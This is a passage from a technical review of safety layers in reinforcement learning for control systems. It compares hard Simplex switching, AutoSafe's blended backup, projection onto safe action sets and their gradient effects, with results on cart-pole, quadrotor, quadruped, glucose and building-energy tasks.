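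$$\tilde a = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \Delta(s) > \Delta_{\min} \\ F s & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

with a threshold $\Delta_{\min}$ between 0 and 1. At 0 the backup waits until the last moment, and at 1 it is always in control.

Suppose the threshold is 0.25 and the cart is 0.3 metres from the centre, moving outwards at 0.58 metres per second. The margin is 0.30, so the switch lets the policy accelerate outwards at 1 metre per second squared. After 0.04 seconds the margin falls to 0.20, the backup controller takes over, and the command jumps from +1 to −2.5. If the policy pushes outwards again as soon as it regains control, the two controllers alternate. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes this chatter as the drawback of a switch that otherwise restricts the task controller as little as possible.

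### What a takeover does to actor and critic

This monitor checks only the state, so the layer passes every proposed action in some states and discards every proposed action in the others. The Simplex filter in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) instead predicts where the proposed action would lead, so the executed action jumps as the proposal changes, as it did for the robot in the aisle.

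In states where the backup controller overrides the policy's proposal, the executed action is $Fs$, which does not contain $\theta$, so the actor (the policy network) gets no pathwise gradient from these states. Training the critic on proposed actions leads to the action aliasing that Markgraf and colleagues describe. If the learner records executed actions instead, the critic has data for only one action in each of these states and must extrapolate the values of all others.

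The critic also has to learn a jump in the return, which neural networks fit poorly. When the cart is just inside the threshold, a slightly larger push carries it into the region where the backup takes over, and the return may drop sharply.

Cao and colleagues conclude that the policy receives little signal about how to avoid future interventions. This does not always hold, because the policy chose the actions before the takeover, and those actions help cause it. *SafeExplorer* (2026) builds on this. It keeps a hard handover to a recovery policy and treats the two policies as one mixed policy. The recovery policy does not depend on $\theta$, so its steps drop out of the score-function gradient, for the same reason that Wang and colleagues' filter did. The main policy's steps remain, and the learner weights them by how well the whole trajectory went, including the recovery. An action that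 led to a long, low-reward recovery therefore counts against the policy. On this basis, *SafeExplorer* claims that its gradient estimate is unbiased, though the estimate could still be imprecise.

### A weighted average in place of the switch

AutoSafe executes

$$\tilde a = (1-\lambda)\, a + \lambda\, a_{\text{safe}},$$

where $a_{\text{safe}} = Fs$ is the backup's action and the weight $\lambda$ rises from 0 deep inside the safe region to 1 at its boundary.

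Cao and colleagues first derive how large $\lambda$ would have to be. They ask for the smallest weight that keeps the probability of an unsafe executed action below a chosen level, and they assume that the margin changes linearly on the way from the proposal to the backup's action. Let the proposals have an average margin $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, measured relative to the threshold, and let the backup's action have margin $\Delta_{\text{safe}}$. Then

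$$\lambda^* = \frac{\beta\sigma - \mu}{\Delta_{\text{safe}} - \mu + \beta\sigma},$$

or 0 if the numerator is negative. The number $\beta$ expresses the accepted risk and is 1.64 for a risk of 5 per cent under a normal distribution. With $\mu = 0.1$, $\sigma = 0.2$ and $\Delta_{\text{safe}} = 0.5$, the backup needs a weight of 0.31. The numerator is the shortfall in safety, and the denominator is how much moving all the way to the backup would gain.

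AutoSafe does not use this formula in operation, because estimating $\sigma$ during training is unreliable. It uses a simpler curve with the same general shape:

$$\lambda = \frac{e^{\,p(1-\tilde\Delta)} - 1}{e^{\,p} - 1}.$$

$\tilde\Delta$ is the margin, rescaled to be 0 at the threshold and 1 at the centre. The policy network outputs the sharpness $p$, between 1 and 25, so training adjusts it too. The 5 per cent guarantee does not apply to this curve, because $p$ does not correspond to a level of risk.

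| Sharpness $p$ | λ at margin 0.6 | λ at margin 0.3 | λ at margin 0.1 | Gradient factor at 0.3 | Variance factor at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a threshold of 0, the proposed action for the cart at margin 0.3 is +1 and the backup action is −2.36. At $p = 1$ the blend executes −0.98, so the cart already brakes. At $p = 5$ it executes +0.27, so the cart keeps accelerating outwards, but more gently than proposed.

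The last two columns of the table follow from the blending formula. A small change in the proposal changes the executed action by $(1-\lambda)$ times as much, so the layer's Jacobian is $(1-\lambda)$ times the identity matrix and the policy's pathwise gradient is multiplied by the same factor. The random part of the proposal is also scaled by $(1-\lambda)$, so its variance is multiplied by $(1-\lambda)^2$. The gradient therefore shrinks gradually towards the boundary. At $p = 1$ and margin 0.3, the policy still gets 41 per cent of its gradient, whereas a hard switch with a threshold above 0.3 would leave it none.

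With less variance, the policy explores less near the boundary and is less likely to cross it by accident. But it also collects less varied data there, so the critic learns less about the states where accurate value estimates matter most.

The sharpness $p$ has its own gradient, which depends on whether the critic assigns a higher value to the backup's action than to the policy's. No term in the objective rewards safety as such. Cao and colleagues train with SAC, which also rewards randomness in the executed actions. Blending reduces that randomness, so this bonus favours a larger $p$ and later intervention. The bonus has a small weight, only 0.005 for the two robots in their tests, but it and the critic's values can both push AutoSafe towards something close to a switch. At $p = 25$, λ climbs from 0.08 to 1 over a distance that a cart moving outwards at 0.5 metres per second covers in 0.06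 seconds, or three control periods at 50 commands per second.

### Four simulated tasks

Cao and colleagues compared the methods on controlling a cart-pole, regulating blood glucose with insulin, flying a quadrotor to a target, and delivering a virtual package over uneven ground with a four-legged robot. Each result is an average over five random seeds. The table gives the return, with the number of safety violations in brackets.

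| Method | Cart-pole | Glucose | Quadrotor | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC without a safety layer | 478.6 (74.4) | −155.0 (24.4) | 0.6 (2,437.2) | 601.5 (1,895.6) |
| Hard switch (Simplex) | 384.5 (0) | −124.0 (0) | 17.5 (50.0) | 1,880.5 (0.2) |
| Projection with barrier functions | 448.2 (43.8) | −143.4 (13.4) | 132.4 (876.6) | 12.9 (17,502.0) |
| AdaLam, a blend without a safety rule | 473.7 (39.8) | −384.1 (0) | 88.8 (47,149.6) | 477.4 (960.6) |
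| AutoSafe | 477.7 (0) | −131.2 (0) | 740.8 (0) | 2,015.2 (0) |

AutoSafe is the only method without violations on all four tasks. It also outperforms the hard switch on every task except glucose, where the switch is slightly ahead. The gap is most striking on the quadrotor, at 740.8 against 17.5. On the quadruped, the averages differ by 135, but the standard deviations are 758 for AutoSafe and 462 for the switch, so the difference is weak evidence that AutoSafe is better there.

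The threshold also matters. The cart-pole and glucose figures use a threshold of 0, while the quadrotor and quadruped figures use 0.5 for both methods. Cao and colleagues report the other settings as well:

| Threshold | Quadrotor, switch | Quadrotor, AutoSafe | Quadruped, switch | Quadruped, AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 142.9 (53.6) | 498.0 (1.0) | 1,558.6 (1.4) | 3,484.7 (1.0) |
| 0.25 | 13.9 (30.4) | 564.0 (0.2) | 2,072.8 (0.6) | 2,549.6 (0.6) |
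| 0.5 | 17.5 (50.0) | 740.8 (0) | 1,880.5 (0.2) | 2,015.2 (0) |
| 0.75 | 22.7 (0) | 693.8 (0) | 1,969.6 (0) | 1,479.2 (0) |
| 1 (backup alone) | 11.2 (0) | 9.9 (0) | 1,416.6 (0) | 1,416.6 (0) |

On the quadruped, AutoSafe's advantage disappears if each method uses its best threshold among those without violations. The returns are then 2,015 for AutoSafe and 1,970 for the switch. A higher threshold also helps the switch on the cart-pole. At 0.75, its return rises to 430.5, which closes about half the gap to AutoSafe, and its standard deviation falls from 128 to 2.4.

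The quadrotor result still holds in this comparison. The return of 17.5 is close to the 11.2 that the backup gets alone, which suggests that the backup was flying most of the time. The computation times also suggest this, though they were measured on a single seed. The switch took 0.31 milliseconds per action on the quadrotor and 2.42 on the cart-pole, and Cao and colleagues attribute such shorter times to the backup replacing a pass through the policy network with a fast matrix multiplication. The policy may have had too little time in control to learn anything.

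On the glucose task, the switch still scores higher than AutoSafe at a threshold of 1 (−129.7 against −141.5), where both methods should reduce to the same backup controller. The gap in the main results may therefore come from noise or from some difference in the set-up, so it is weak evidence about whether switching works better than blending.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the gradient, because AutoSafe also intervenes earlier and reduces the exploration noise, and either of these could explain part of its success. A run with $p$ fixed at 25 would have approximated a hard switch within the same code. Cao and colleagues did compare the learned $p$ with values that rise on a fixed schedule, and the fixed schedules did about as well on every task except the quadrotor.

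### When the backup wants something else

A separate cart-pole test shows the conflict between policy and backup more directly. The backup always steers the cart to the centre of the rail, while the policy's target is 0, 0.1 or 0.2 metres from the centre. The further the target is from the centre, the more the two controllers disagree.

With the hard switch, interventions became less frequent at first. For the two distant targets, this decline stopped after about 20,000 steps, just as the critic's loss (its prediction error in training) began to rise steeply, and the policy stopped improving. AutoSafe handled all three targets. Its λ fell during training, and the learned $p$ was higher for the more distant targets, so the policy relied less on a backup that steered toward the wrong place.

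Cao and colleagues attribute the critic's errors to persistent interventions, and the timing fits. Which action the learner stores may also contribute, because in Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark, recording the executed action helped training under projection but impaired it under replacement. In the same benchmark, policies behind provably safe layers learned about as fast as unprotected ones or faster, and replacement performed very well with few interventions. Hard replacement therefore does not always destabilise training, and problems seem to start when the backup keeps pulling the system away from the goal.

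Cao and colleagues also trained a policy on a real cart-pole. A Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, ran the policy at 50 commands per second while a remote workstation sent it updated weights. In all three runs, which used AutoSafe, the return rose and λ fell, and the authors describe the interaction as safe throughout. This is good evidence that AutoSafe is practical on modest hardware, but they did not test the hard switch on the real cart-pole, so the runs do not show which method learns better.

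### Conditions for a safe blend

Cao and colleagues point out that a blend of two permitted actions is itself permitted if the action limits form a convex set, such as a box. This guarantees only that the motors can execute the blend, not that the blend is safe. For example, a robot heading for a pillar could safely steer left or right, but an equal blend of the two would drive it into the pillar.

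A blend of two safe actions is sure to be safe if the set of safe actions in that state is convex. This is true for the cart on the rail, because its next state depends linearly on the action and the ellipse is convex. If two actions keep the cart's state inside the ellipse, every blend of them does too.

Near the boundary the policy's proposal is usually unsafe, so this argument no longer helps, and the guarantee has to come from what happens at the boundary. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025) gives three conditions: the backup alone must keep the system inside the region forever, λ must equal 1 on the region's boundary, and the blended controller must be locally Lipschitz in the state, so that it has no jumps. The system can then never leave the region, because only the backup acts at the boundary.

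The theorem assumes that the weight changes continuously with the state. But a digital controller holds each action for a control period, and if $p$ is high, the system can cross the boundary within a few periods of λ being small. AutoSafe therefore keeps a hard trigger, which sets λ to 1 at the boundary and beyond. With a monitor that looks only at the state, as in the experiments, λ reaches 1 without a jump, but the gradient is zero from there on, as in Simplex. If the monitor also checked the proposed action, a single unsafe proposal would make λ jump to 1.

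The theorem also needs a backup that keeps the system inside the certified region. Cao and colleagues design theirs for a linear model that leaves out the system's unknown nonlinear part. At a threshold of 0, AutoSafe averaged one violation on each of the two robots, so the certified region was not quite safe in practice. Raising the threshold to 0.5 removed the violations but excluded much of the region. For the quadrotor, which has 12 state dimensions, the part of the ellipsoid with a margin above 0.5 is only 1.6 per cent of its volume.

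AdaLam is a baseline that blends the policy with the backup without linking λ to the margin. It draws on *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues, 2024), which combines the policy with a safety controller through a learned "focus module". Cao and colleagues' version trains the weight only for task performance. Violations increased sharply whenever the backup's share fell, and reached about 47,000 on the quadrotor.

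The barrier-function baseline is weak, so its results are little evidence about well-built barrier filters. A control barrier function limits how fast the system may approach a boundary, and the filter picks the nearest action that respects the limit. A sound filter of this kind should have no violations, yet this one had 17,502 on the quadruped. Cao and colleagues report that its optimisation problem often had no solution near the boundary and that they did not tune it further. The formula they give suggests a more basic fault. It uses the distance to each limit as the barrier function. For a position limit, the rate of change of that distance is the speed, which the motor's present force does not immediately affect, so the filter's condition does not contain the action at all.

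### Other blends

Blending is older than AutoSafe, and its most impressive physical test is in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), which describes flights of a modified F-16 fighter jet with a blended filter. The blending weight is $\lambda = e^{-\beta h}$, where $h$ measures how much room would remain if the backup took over now, and $\beta$ sets how early the filter intervenes. The backup was a level 180-degree turn. For the g-force limit, the filter clipped the command instead of blending. In fourteen tests over five flights, a pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, and the filter held them, apart from brief g-force overshoots of a fraction of a g. This was a hard test of safety, but it involved no learning, so it provides no evidence about gradients.

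The same kind of weight did worse in van Wijk and colleagues' simulations. They gave the nominal controller a target on the far side of the boundary, so that it and the backup worked against each other. A simple cart-like system oscillated at the edge of the safe region. A simulated aircraft stayed on the right side of a virtual fence, but λ swung between 0 and 1 and the aircraft rolled back and forth, so a smooth formula does not guarantee smooth motion. A policy whose goal lies near the boundary is likely to create the same conflict.

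Their remedy is to compute, at each moment, the smallest weight that satisfies the safety conditions along the backup's predicted path, and with it the oscillations disappeared. The weight has a closed formula, and computing it for the aircraft requires 24 differential equations, compared with 72 for the full barrier-function method. *Risk-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Control of Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) likewise optimises a single weight so that the safe controller intervenes no more than is needed to meet a high-probability safety constraint.

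For training, however, the smallest sufficient weight can remove the gradient, a problem that a weight based on the state alone avoids. Suppose the cart may accelerate outwards by at most 0.2. For a proposal of 1, the smallest sufficient weight reduces the command to exactly 0.2, and for a proposal of 2, a larger weight reduces it to 0.2 again. With one action dimension, this blend is a projection, as van Wijk and colleagues find for their cart-like system, so the command again stays constant over a range of proposals and the gradient there is zero. AutoSafe keeps its gradient because it intervenes more than necessary and still lets the proposal influence the command when it does.

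*Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) also replaces switching with a smooth gate between a nominal and a safe mode, for systems with limited perception. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) instead keeps Simplex switching, partly because blended designs are hard to certify formally.

### New work with hard switches

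No independent group seems to have replicated AutoSafe yet, and several learning methods from 2026 keep a hard fallback. *RECREG* (2026) trains its backup policy alongside the task policy and overrides the task policy whenever the state leaves the set where the backup can keep the system safe with high enough probability. A learned backup needs no hand-built model, but early in training it may be wrong about what is safe.

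*Learning When to Act* (2026) tested how a hard override affects training. Its policies choose both an action and how long to wait before the next one, and longer waits reduce communication. Without the override and its accompanying penalty, the average wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 on a cart-pole and from 0.281 to 0.222 on a quadrotor. The experiment removed both together, so the penalty may account for some of the difference.

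Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) prove in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that their method, SOOPER, stays safe throughout learning and converges to an optimal policy, even though it falls back on a conservative policy whenever necessary. SOOPER learns a probabilistic model of the system and uses it to decide where to explore and when to fall back, so it does not depend on a gradient through the switch the way an actor-critic method with the safety layer inside the policy does.

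## Projecting onto the nearest safe action in actor-critic training

Projection onto a fixed convex set is continuous, so it does not bias the pathwise gradient as replacement does. But a policy that learns through a projection can stop improving even when a better safe action is available, because the gradient, though correct, is zero or points only along the edge of the safe set.

### The Jacobian of a projection

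Suppose one flat limit separates safe actions from unsafe ones, so that an action is safe if $n^\top a \le b$. Here $n$ is a vector of length 1 that stands at right angles to the limit and points to the unsafe side. An unsafe proposal exceeds the limit by $n^\top a - b$, and the shortest way back runs straight against $n$:

$$\tilde a = a - (n^\top a - b)\, n .$$

Differentiating with respect to $a$ gives the Jacobian:

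$$\frac{\partial \tilde a}{\partial a} = I - n n^\top .$$

Multiplying a vector by $nn^\top$ gives its part along $n$, so the Jacobian removes that part of the gradient and leaves the rest unchanged. The same formula applies to the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues, who learn the limit from data. Their neural network takes the state and predicts how strongly each component of the action changes a measured quantity, such as the distance to a wall. The vector $n$ is this prediction scaled to length 1.

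Most safe sets have several limits, and some of the limits are curved. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, derive the Jacobian for this general case from the optimality conditions of the projection problem. At the nearest safe action, the pull towards the proposal exactly balances the push from the limits that bind. If the proposal shifts slightly, the balance must still hold and the same limits must still bind. Differentiating both requirements gives a system of linear equations for the change in the executed action. The implicit function theorem guarantees a unique solution as long as the binding limits are independent of each other and the nearest action is a strict minimum. The solution is

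$$M = N \left(N^\top H N\right)^{-1} N^\top .$$

The columns of $N$ are the directions in which the action can move along all the binding limits at once. The matrix $H$ is the identity plus a term for the curvature of the limits. If the limits are flat, $H = I$ and so $M = NN^\top$, which equals $I - nn^\top$ when there is a single limit. Where limits meet in a corner and block every direction, $M$ is zero.

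Where the edge of the safe set is curved, projection also shrinks the part of the gradient it doesn't remove. For example, if the safe set is a disc of radius 1 and the proposed action is 4 units from its centre, $H$ is 4 times the identity, so the policy receives a quarter of the gradient along the edge.

The Jacobian does not exist at the kink. Gros and colleagues ignore this case because the states where it occurs have probability zero.

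A differentiable optimisation layer is a software component that solves the projection problem when the policy acts and the linear equations when the learning algorithm needs the gradient.

### A correct gradient that stops too early

An action has two coordinates and is safe if the first is at most 1. The reward is minus the squared length of the executed action, so the best action is (0, 0), which is safe. The policy proposes (2, 0.5) and the layer executes (1, 0.5). The reward's gradient there is (−2, −1), so gradient ascent would decrease both coordinates. The projection's Jacobian sets the first component to zero, and the policy receives (0, −1).

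With a step size of 0.1, each update shrinks the second coordinate by a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.4 to 0.32, while the first stays at 2. Learning ends with a proposal of (2, 0), an executed action of (1, 0) and a reward of −1, although (0, 0) would earn 0. Every proposal with a first coordinate above 1 and a second coordinate of 0 earns the same −1, so the objective is flat there and a more accurate gradient would not help.

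The outcome depends on the starting point. From (0.9, 0.5), the policy receives the whole gradient and reaches (0, 0). A neural network also shares its weights across states, so updates from states where the layer is inactive may happen to move a stuck proposal back into the safe set. This becomes less likely the more often the layer intervenes.

Gros and colleagues warn that an actor-critic method that leaves out $M$ generally has a biased gradient. In this example, however, the biased gradient would be (−2, −1), which would lead to the optimum. Passthrough methods omit the Jacobian on purpose.

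### From OptLayer to the zero-gradient problem

*OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017) adds a differentiable projection after the policy of a six-joint industrial robot arm. The projection enforces 36 limits on the joints and 20 on collisions. The paper leaves differentiating through the projection to future work and trains the policy with TRPO (trust-region policy optimisation), a score-function method. The projection's Jacobian therefore never enters the policy gradient in its experiments.

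The experiments compared which actions the policy should learn from. Without the layer, the policy took 5,350 simulated episodes to reach an average reward of 700 and never properly learned to avoid collisions. With the layer and updates on the proposed actions, it took 4,950 episodes. Updates on the executed actions alone failed, which the authors believe was because those actions lay too far from anything the policy would have proposed. The fastest variant took 3,250 episodes. It made one update on the proposed actions, with the reward reduced according to the size of the violation, and another on the executed actions, with the full reward. On the real arm, the layer kept the robot from touching a cake during six hours of training.

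Dalal and colleagues combined their closed-form layer with DDPG, which uses pathwise gradients. They report no violations and faster convergence than without the layer. This is weak evidence that the projection doesn't harm learning, because every violation ended the episode, which cut short the experience of the learner without the layer. The layer also removes at most one direction from the gradient, because its formula covers only one binding limit.

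Gros and colleagues asked whether learning with a projection can still reach an optimal policy. They concluded that in Q-learning, which picks the action with the highest learned value, projecting that action onto the safe set can reduce the return. Suppose the value of an action is $-(x^2 + 1.6xy + y^2)$, with $x = a_1 - 2$ and $y = a_2$, and again only $a_1 \le 1$ is safe. The best action overall is (2, 0), and its projection (1, 0) has the value −1. But (1, 0.8) is also safe and has the value −0.36. The remedy is to search the safe set directly for the action with the highest value.

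For random policies, they proved that the score-function gradient stays correct if it uses the log-probability of the original proposal, a result Markgraf and colleagues later adopted. The proof replaces the projection with a smooth approximation that sends different proposals to different executed actions. The density of an executed action is then the density of its proposal times a stretching factor that does not depend on the policy's weights. The factor therefore drops out of the gradient, and the result still holds as the approximation approaches the projection. Their only simulation uses a random policy, so it does not test the deterministic case, where the Jacobian matters.

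### A remedy that never differentiates the projection

Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021) named the "zero-gradient problem" in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*. They expect it to be worst early in training, when the network's proposed actions may lie far outside the safe set.

Their clearest evidence comes from a simulated bike-sharing system, where the policy distributes 150 bikes over five stations that hold 35 each. They trained DDPG through a differentiable projection. The gradient for the executed action was never zero, but the gradient for the proposed action was close to zero for most of the training, and the policy learned almost nothing. The shape of the safe set helps explain this. Nearly every proposal needs a correction because the numbers must add up to 150. The safe set is also small because the stations have only 25 free places in total, and the projection of a distant proposal onto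 a small set with corners often lands on a corner, where the Jacobian of the projection is zero.

Lin and colleagues use the Frank-Wolfe method, a way of optimising within a constrained set, to avoid the Jacobian. To apply it to the example above, suppose that each coordinate must also lie between −1 and 1.

1. Project the proposal (2, 0.5) to (1, 0.5) and take the critic's gradient there, (−2, −1).
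2. Find the safe action that lies furthest in the direction of this gradient, which is the corner (−1, −1).
3. Move a fraction of the way towards it. With a fraction of 0.1, this gives the reference action (0.8, 0.35).
4. Adjust the policy's weights by one gradient step so that its proposal moves closer to the reference action.

The policy now receives a training signal in the first coordinate too, because the last step compares the policy's output with a fixed target. Lin and colleagues prove that if the policy stores one action per state, no update makes it worse and it converges to a stationary point. The proof does not extend to neural networks. Without constraints, the neural network version reduces to DDPG.

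The table gives average returns over the last ten evaluations, with five random seeds per method. All four methods build on DDPG.

| Task | Frank-Wolfe | Projection | Projection with reward penalty | Differentiable projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing, five stations | −15,132 | −16,123 | −16,123 | −16,686 |
| Communication network | 13,771 | 1,514 | 9,010 | 1,668 |
| Two-joint arm | −4.76 | −11.15 | −8.66 | −7.25 |
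| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 6,513 | 2,747 | 3,065 | 1,399 |

The Frank-Wolfe method performs best in every comparison, and on the running robot its proposals violated the limit in only 3 per cent of steps. But the methods in the two middle columns had a separate handicap. Their critics learned from executed actions, while the policy update took the critic's gradient at the proposed actions, which were mostly outside the safe set, where the critic had no data. Lin and colleagues attribute the slow learning to this mismatch. The comparison therefore cannot show how well a projection inside the environment works when the critic learns from proposals, as in the work of Markgraf and colleagues.

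### One flat stretch, in the critic or in the Jacobian

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best possible return is the same whether the layer is placed in the policy or in the environment. The proof uses the fact that every safe action projects to itself, so any safe policy has a counterpart under the other placement with the same return. As they acknowledge, this result has little bearing on training, because learners with continuous actions rarely find an optimal policy.

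Their result that A2C makes identical updates under both placements is more useful in practice. It holds because the update combines rewards, state values and the log-probabilities of proposed actions, none of which depends on the layer's placement.

That argument fails for TD3, whose critic takes the action as input. With the layer in the environment, a perfect critic gives all aliased proposals the same value, and Markgraf and colleagues call this a flat-lining critic. In the example, its value is −1.25 at both (2, 0.5) and (1.5, 0.5). Its gradient at (2, 0.5) is (0, −1), the same gradient the policy would receive through the layer's Jacobian. A perfect critic therefore leaves the policy stuck in either arrangement. The problem is worse at corners, where a wedge of proposals projects to one point.

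The errors of a learned critic can help. A neural network tends to round off the sharp bend in the value at the edge of the safe set. In the example, the value rises steeply just inside the edge as the first coordinate falls, and a rounded critic extends some of that slope outside the edge, where it pushes the proposal back towards the safe set. This isn't guaranteed, and far from the edge the critic's errors could push the proposal either way. When the layer is part of the policy, training doesn't get this benefit, because the layer's Jacobian is calculated exactly.

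Markgraf and colleagues illustrate the effect with one state of a simulated quadrotor. They trained a critic for that state, then improved one action over 50 gradient steps. Without a layer, the action reached the optimum, which was safe. With the layer in the environment, the proposed action never entered the safe set, and its projection would also have missed the optimum. With the layer in the policy, the proposed action made no progress perpendicular to the edge of the safe set. In a second illustration, from a navigation task, it got stuck in a corner of the safe set.

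### Three ways to pull the proposal back

The usual remedy for a layer in the environment is to deduct a penalty from the reward for every correction:

$$h = w \,\lVert a - \tilde a \rVert^2 .$$

The weight $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. The critic learns lower values for proposals far outside the safe set than for proposals near it, so its value now slopes where it was flat. In the example with $w = 1$, the first coordinate of (2, 0.5) now receives a gradient of −2. In principle the penalty need not lower the best return, since a deterministic policy can propose the corrected action and incur no penalty.

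If the layer is in the policy, a reward penalty cannot fix the gradient, because the chain rule still multiplies everything by the Jacobian. Earlier work therefore adds the distance $h$, which depends directly on the proposal, to the policy's own training loss. In the example with a step size of 0.1, the excess over the limit shrinks from 1 to 0.8 to 0.64, and to about 0.01 after 20 updates, but never reaches zero. The first coordinate of the executed action stays at 1 throughout, so the term makes the proposal almost safe without improving what the robot does.

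Markgraf and colleagues conclude that the distance term can bring a proposal only to the boundary of the safe set. This holds for exact gradients and small steps. But an optimiser with momentum or noisy gradients may well overshoot the boundary, and a slight overshoot would restore the full gradient and let the example continue to (0, 0).

Their own proposal is a penalty critic, a second network $Q_{\text{pen}}$ that takes the state and the proposal and predicts the discounted sum of all present and future corrections. The policy raises the predicted return and lowers the predicted corrections:

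$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial Q(s,\tilde a)}{\partial \tilde a}\,\frac{\partial \tilde a}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial Q_{\text{pen}}(s,a)}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta}\right].$$

The second term bypasses the layer's Jacobian. In a one-state demonstration, the penalty critic moved the action into the interior of the safe set, while the distance term moved it only to the edge. The paper attributes the penalty critic's advantage to its accounting for future corrections, since the distance term counts only the present one.

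Predicting future corrections cannot fully explain how the proposed action crosses the edge of the safe set. Those corrections depend on the executed action, which stays the same while an unsafe proposal moves straight towards the edge. In that direction, a perfect penalty critic would have the same slope as the distance term, and that slope would fade to zero at the edge. The crossing probably comes from the smoothness of the learned critic, another case where an imperfect critic helps. Predicting future corrections can still matter along the edge and inside the safe set, where changing the proposal changes the executed action.

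All three remedies still move an unsafe proposed action to the nearest safe one. Radial maps instead spread unsafe proposed actions through the interior of the safe set, which avoids the flat stretch.

### Results on four tasks

Markgraf and colleagues tested both placements and all three remedies with TD3 and A2C. They trained each version seven times and evaluated every run on ten random seeds. They tried four penalty weights (0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2) and tuned the other settings on the unprotected learners.

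Two of the tasks are to balance a pendulum and a quadrotor. Their safe sets surround the balanced position, so safe actions are similar to those that perform well. In the "seeker" task, a point robot has to take the shortest path around an obstacle to a goal, and the best safe action usually lies on the boundary. In the last task, the policy controls a building's battery and heat pump to keep the temperature comfortable at low cost. How closely safety and performance align in this task varies over the day.

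The table shows average returns for TD3. For each remedy it gives the result with the best of the four weights.

| Task | In environment | In environment, reward penalty | In policy | In policy, distance term | In policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Seeker | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
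| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, placing the layer in the policy did clearly worse on three tasks, partly because several runs failed to converge. The pendulum was the exception, even though it has only one action dimension and each intervention therefore removes the entire gradient. This may be because the trained pendulum policy needed only about 4 interventions per episode, while the quadrotor policy needed almost 200. How often the layer intervenes seems to matter more than how much of the gradient it removes each time.

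Both remedies for the policy placement raised the return on every task. The penalty critic did better on the two balancing tasks and the building task, and the distance term did better on the seeker task. This fits the fact that only the penalty critic can move actions into the interior of the safe set. If the best action lies on the boundary, that ability is of little use, and the simpler distance term learns more efficiently.

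In the paper's statistical tests, at least one of the two improved policy versions always matched or beat the environment version with a reward penalty. This comparison slightly favours the policy placement, because it had two remedies with four weights each, while the environment placement had one remedy with four weights. The reward penalty also made the environment version weaker on the pendulum and the building, where it lowered the return at every weight. Compared with the better environment version on each task, the policy placement has a higher average on three tasks and a slightly lower one on the quadrotor. However, the results vary widely, with standard deviations of around 20 for most versions on the seeker task.

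An engineer may also care about how often the safety layer intervenes. On the quadrotor with a weight of 2, the reward penalty cut interventions from 194 to 46 per episode. The layer still intervened 135 times with the penalty critic and 193 times with the distance term, so those policies relied on it for most of their actions. On the building task, a reward penalty with a weight of 1 eliminated interventions, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. For a policy that must later run without its layer, the reward penalty looks like the better training method, even where its return is lower.

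A large weight can also increase interventions. On the seeker task, a reward penalty with a weight of 2 raised them from 84 to 97 per episode and lowered the return to −48.1. One possible reason is that the penalty grows with the square of the correction, so a policy incurs very little penalty for many small corrections.

### What A2C adds

With A2C, the two placements produced identical results, as proved. Aliasing still impaired learning, even with a score-function gradient. On the pendulum, plain A2C needed 170 interventions per episode and had a return of −177, far below plain TD3. If almost all sampled actions are unsafe and project to the same action, their outcomes provide almost no information about which sample was better.

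A reward penalty raised the pendulum return to −24.6 at the best weight, but only to −156 at the worst. The distance term, which Markgraf and colleagues applied to the mean of the policy's distribution, gave returns between −7.1 and −8.0 at every weight. On the quadrotor, the penalty did better than the distance term, with a return of −50.3 compared with −58.6, and using neither gave −66.1.

On the seeker task, every remedy made A2C worse. Plain A2C returned −19.5, better than any TD3 version in the table. A designer who can choose the learning algorithm may therefore gain more from that choice than from repairing the projection's gradient.

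### The cost in computation

Differentiating through the projection made TD3 training take 3.6 to 12.5 times as long as with the plain layer in the environment. A reward penalty added no measurable time. The seeker task had the smallest slowdown because its layer only has to check whether one action lies in a given set. For the other three tasks, the layer has to ensure that every state the system could reach in the next step under any expected disturbance is in a safe region. This makes the optimisation problem larger, and the slowdown reached a factor of 12 on the quadrotor and building tasks.

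Markgraf and colleagues used cvxpylayers, a general-purpose library for differentiable optimisation, and expect newer software to narrow the gap. Some of the computation can already be avoided when the safe set is simple. With a single linear constraint, the Jacobian is $I - nn^\top$, so the backward pass needs only a few multiplications.

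## Replacing the safety layer's derivative in a differentiable simulator

A differentiable simulator uses the equations of motion to compute how an action should change, so a policy trained with one mostly loses the accidental help that TD3 got from its critic's errors. Such simulators are attractive because they make training more efficient. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) points out that PPO treats the physics as a black box and needs millions of interactions to estimate a gradient that a differentiable simulator can compute exactly.

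Walter and colleagues describe their method as the first to train a policy this way with a provably safe layer. They used short-horizon actor-critic (SHAC). The safety layer acts at every step in SHAC's short window, so the gradient includes the layer's Jacobian at each step.

### The chain of derivatives

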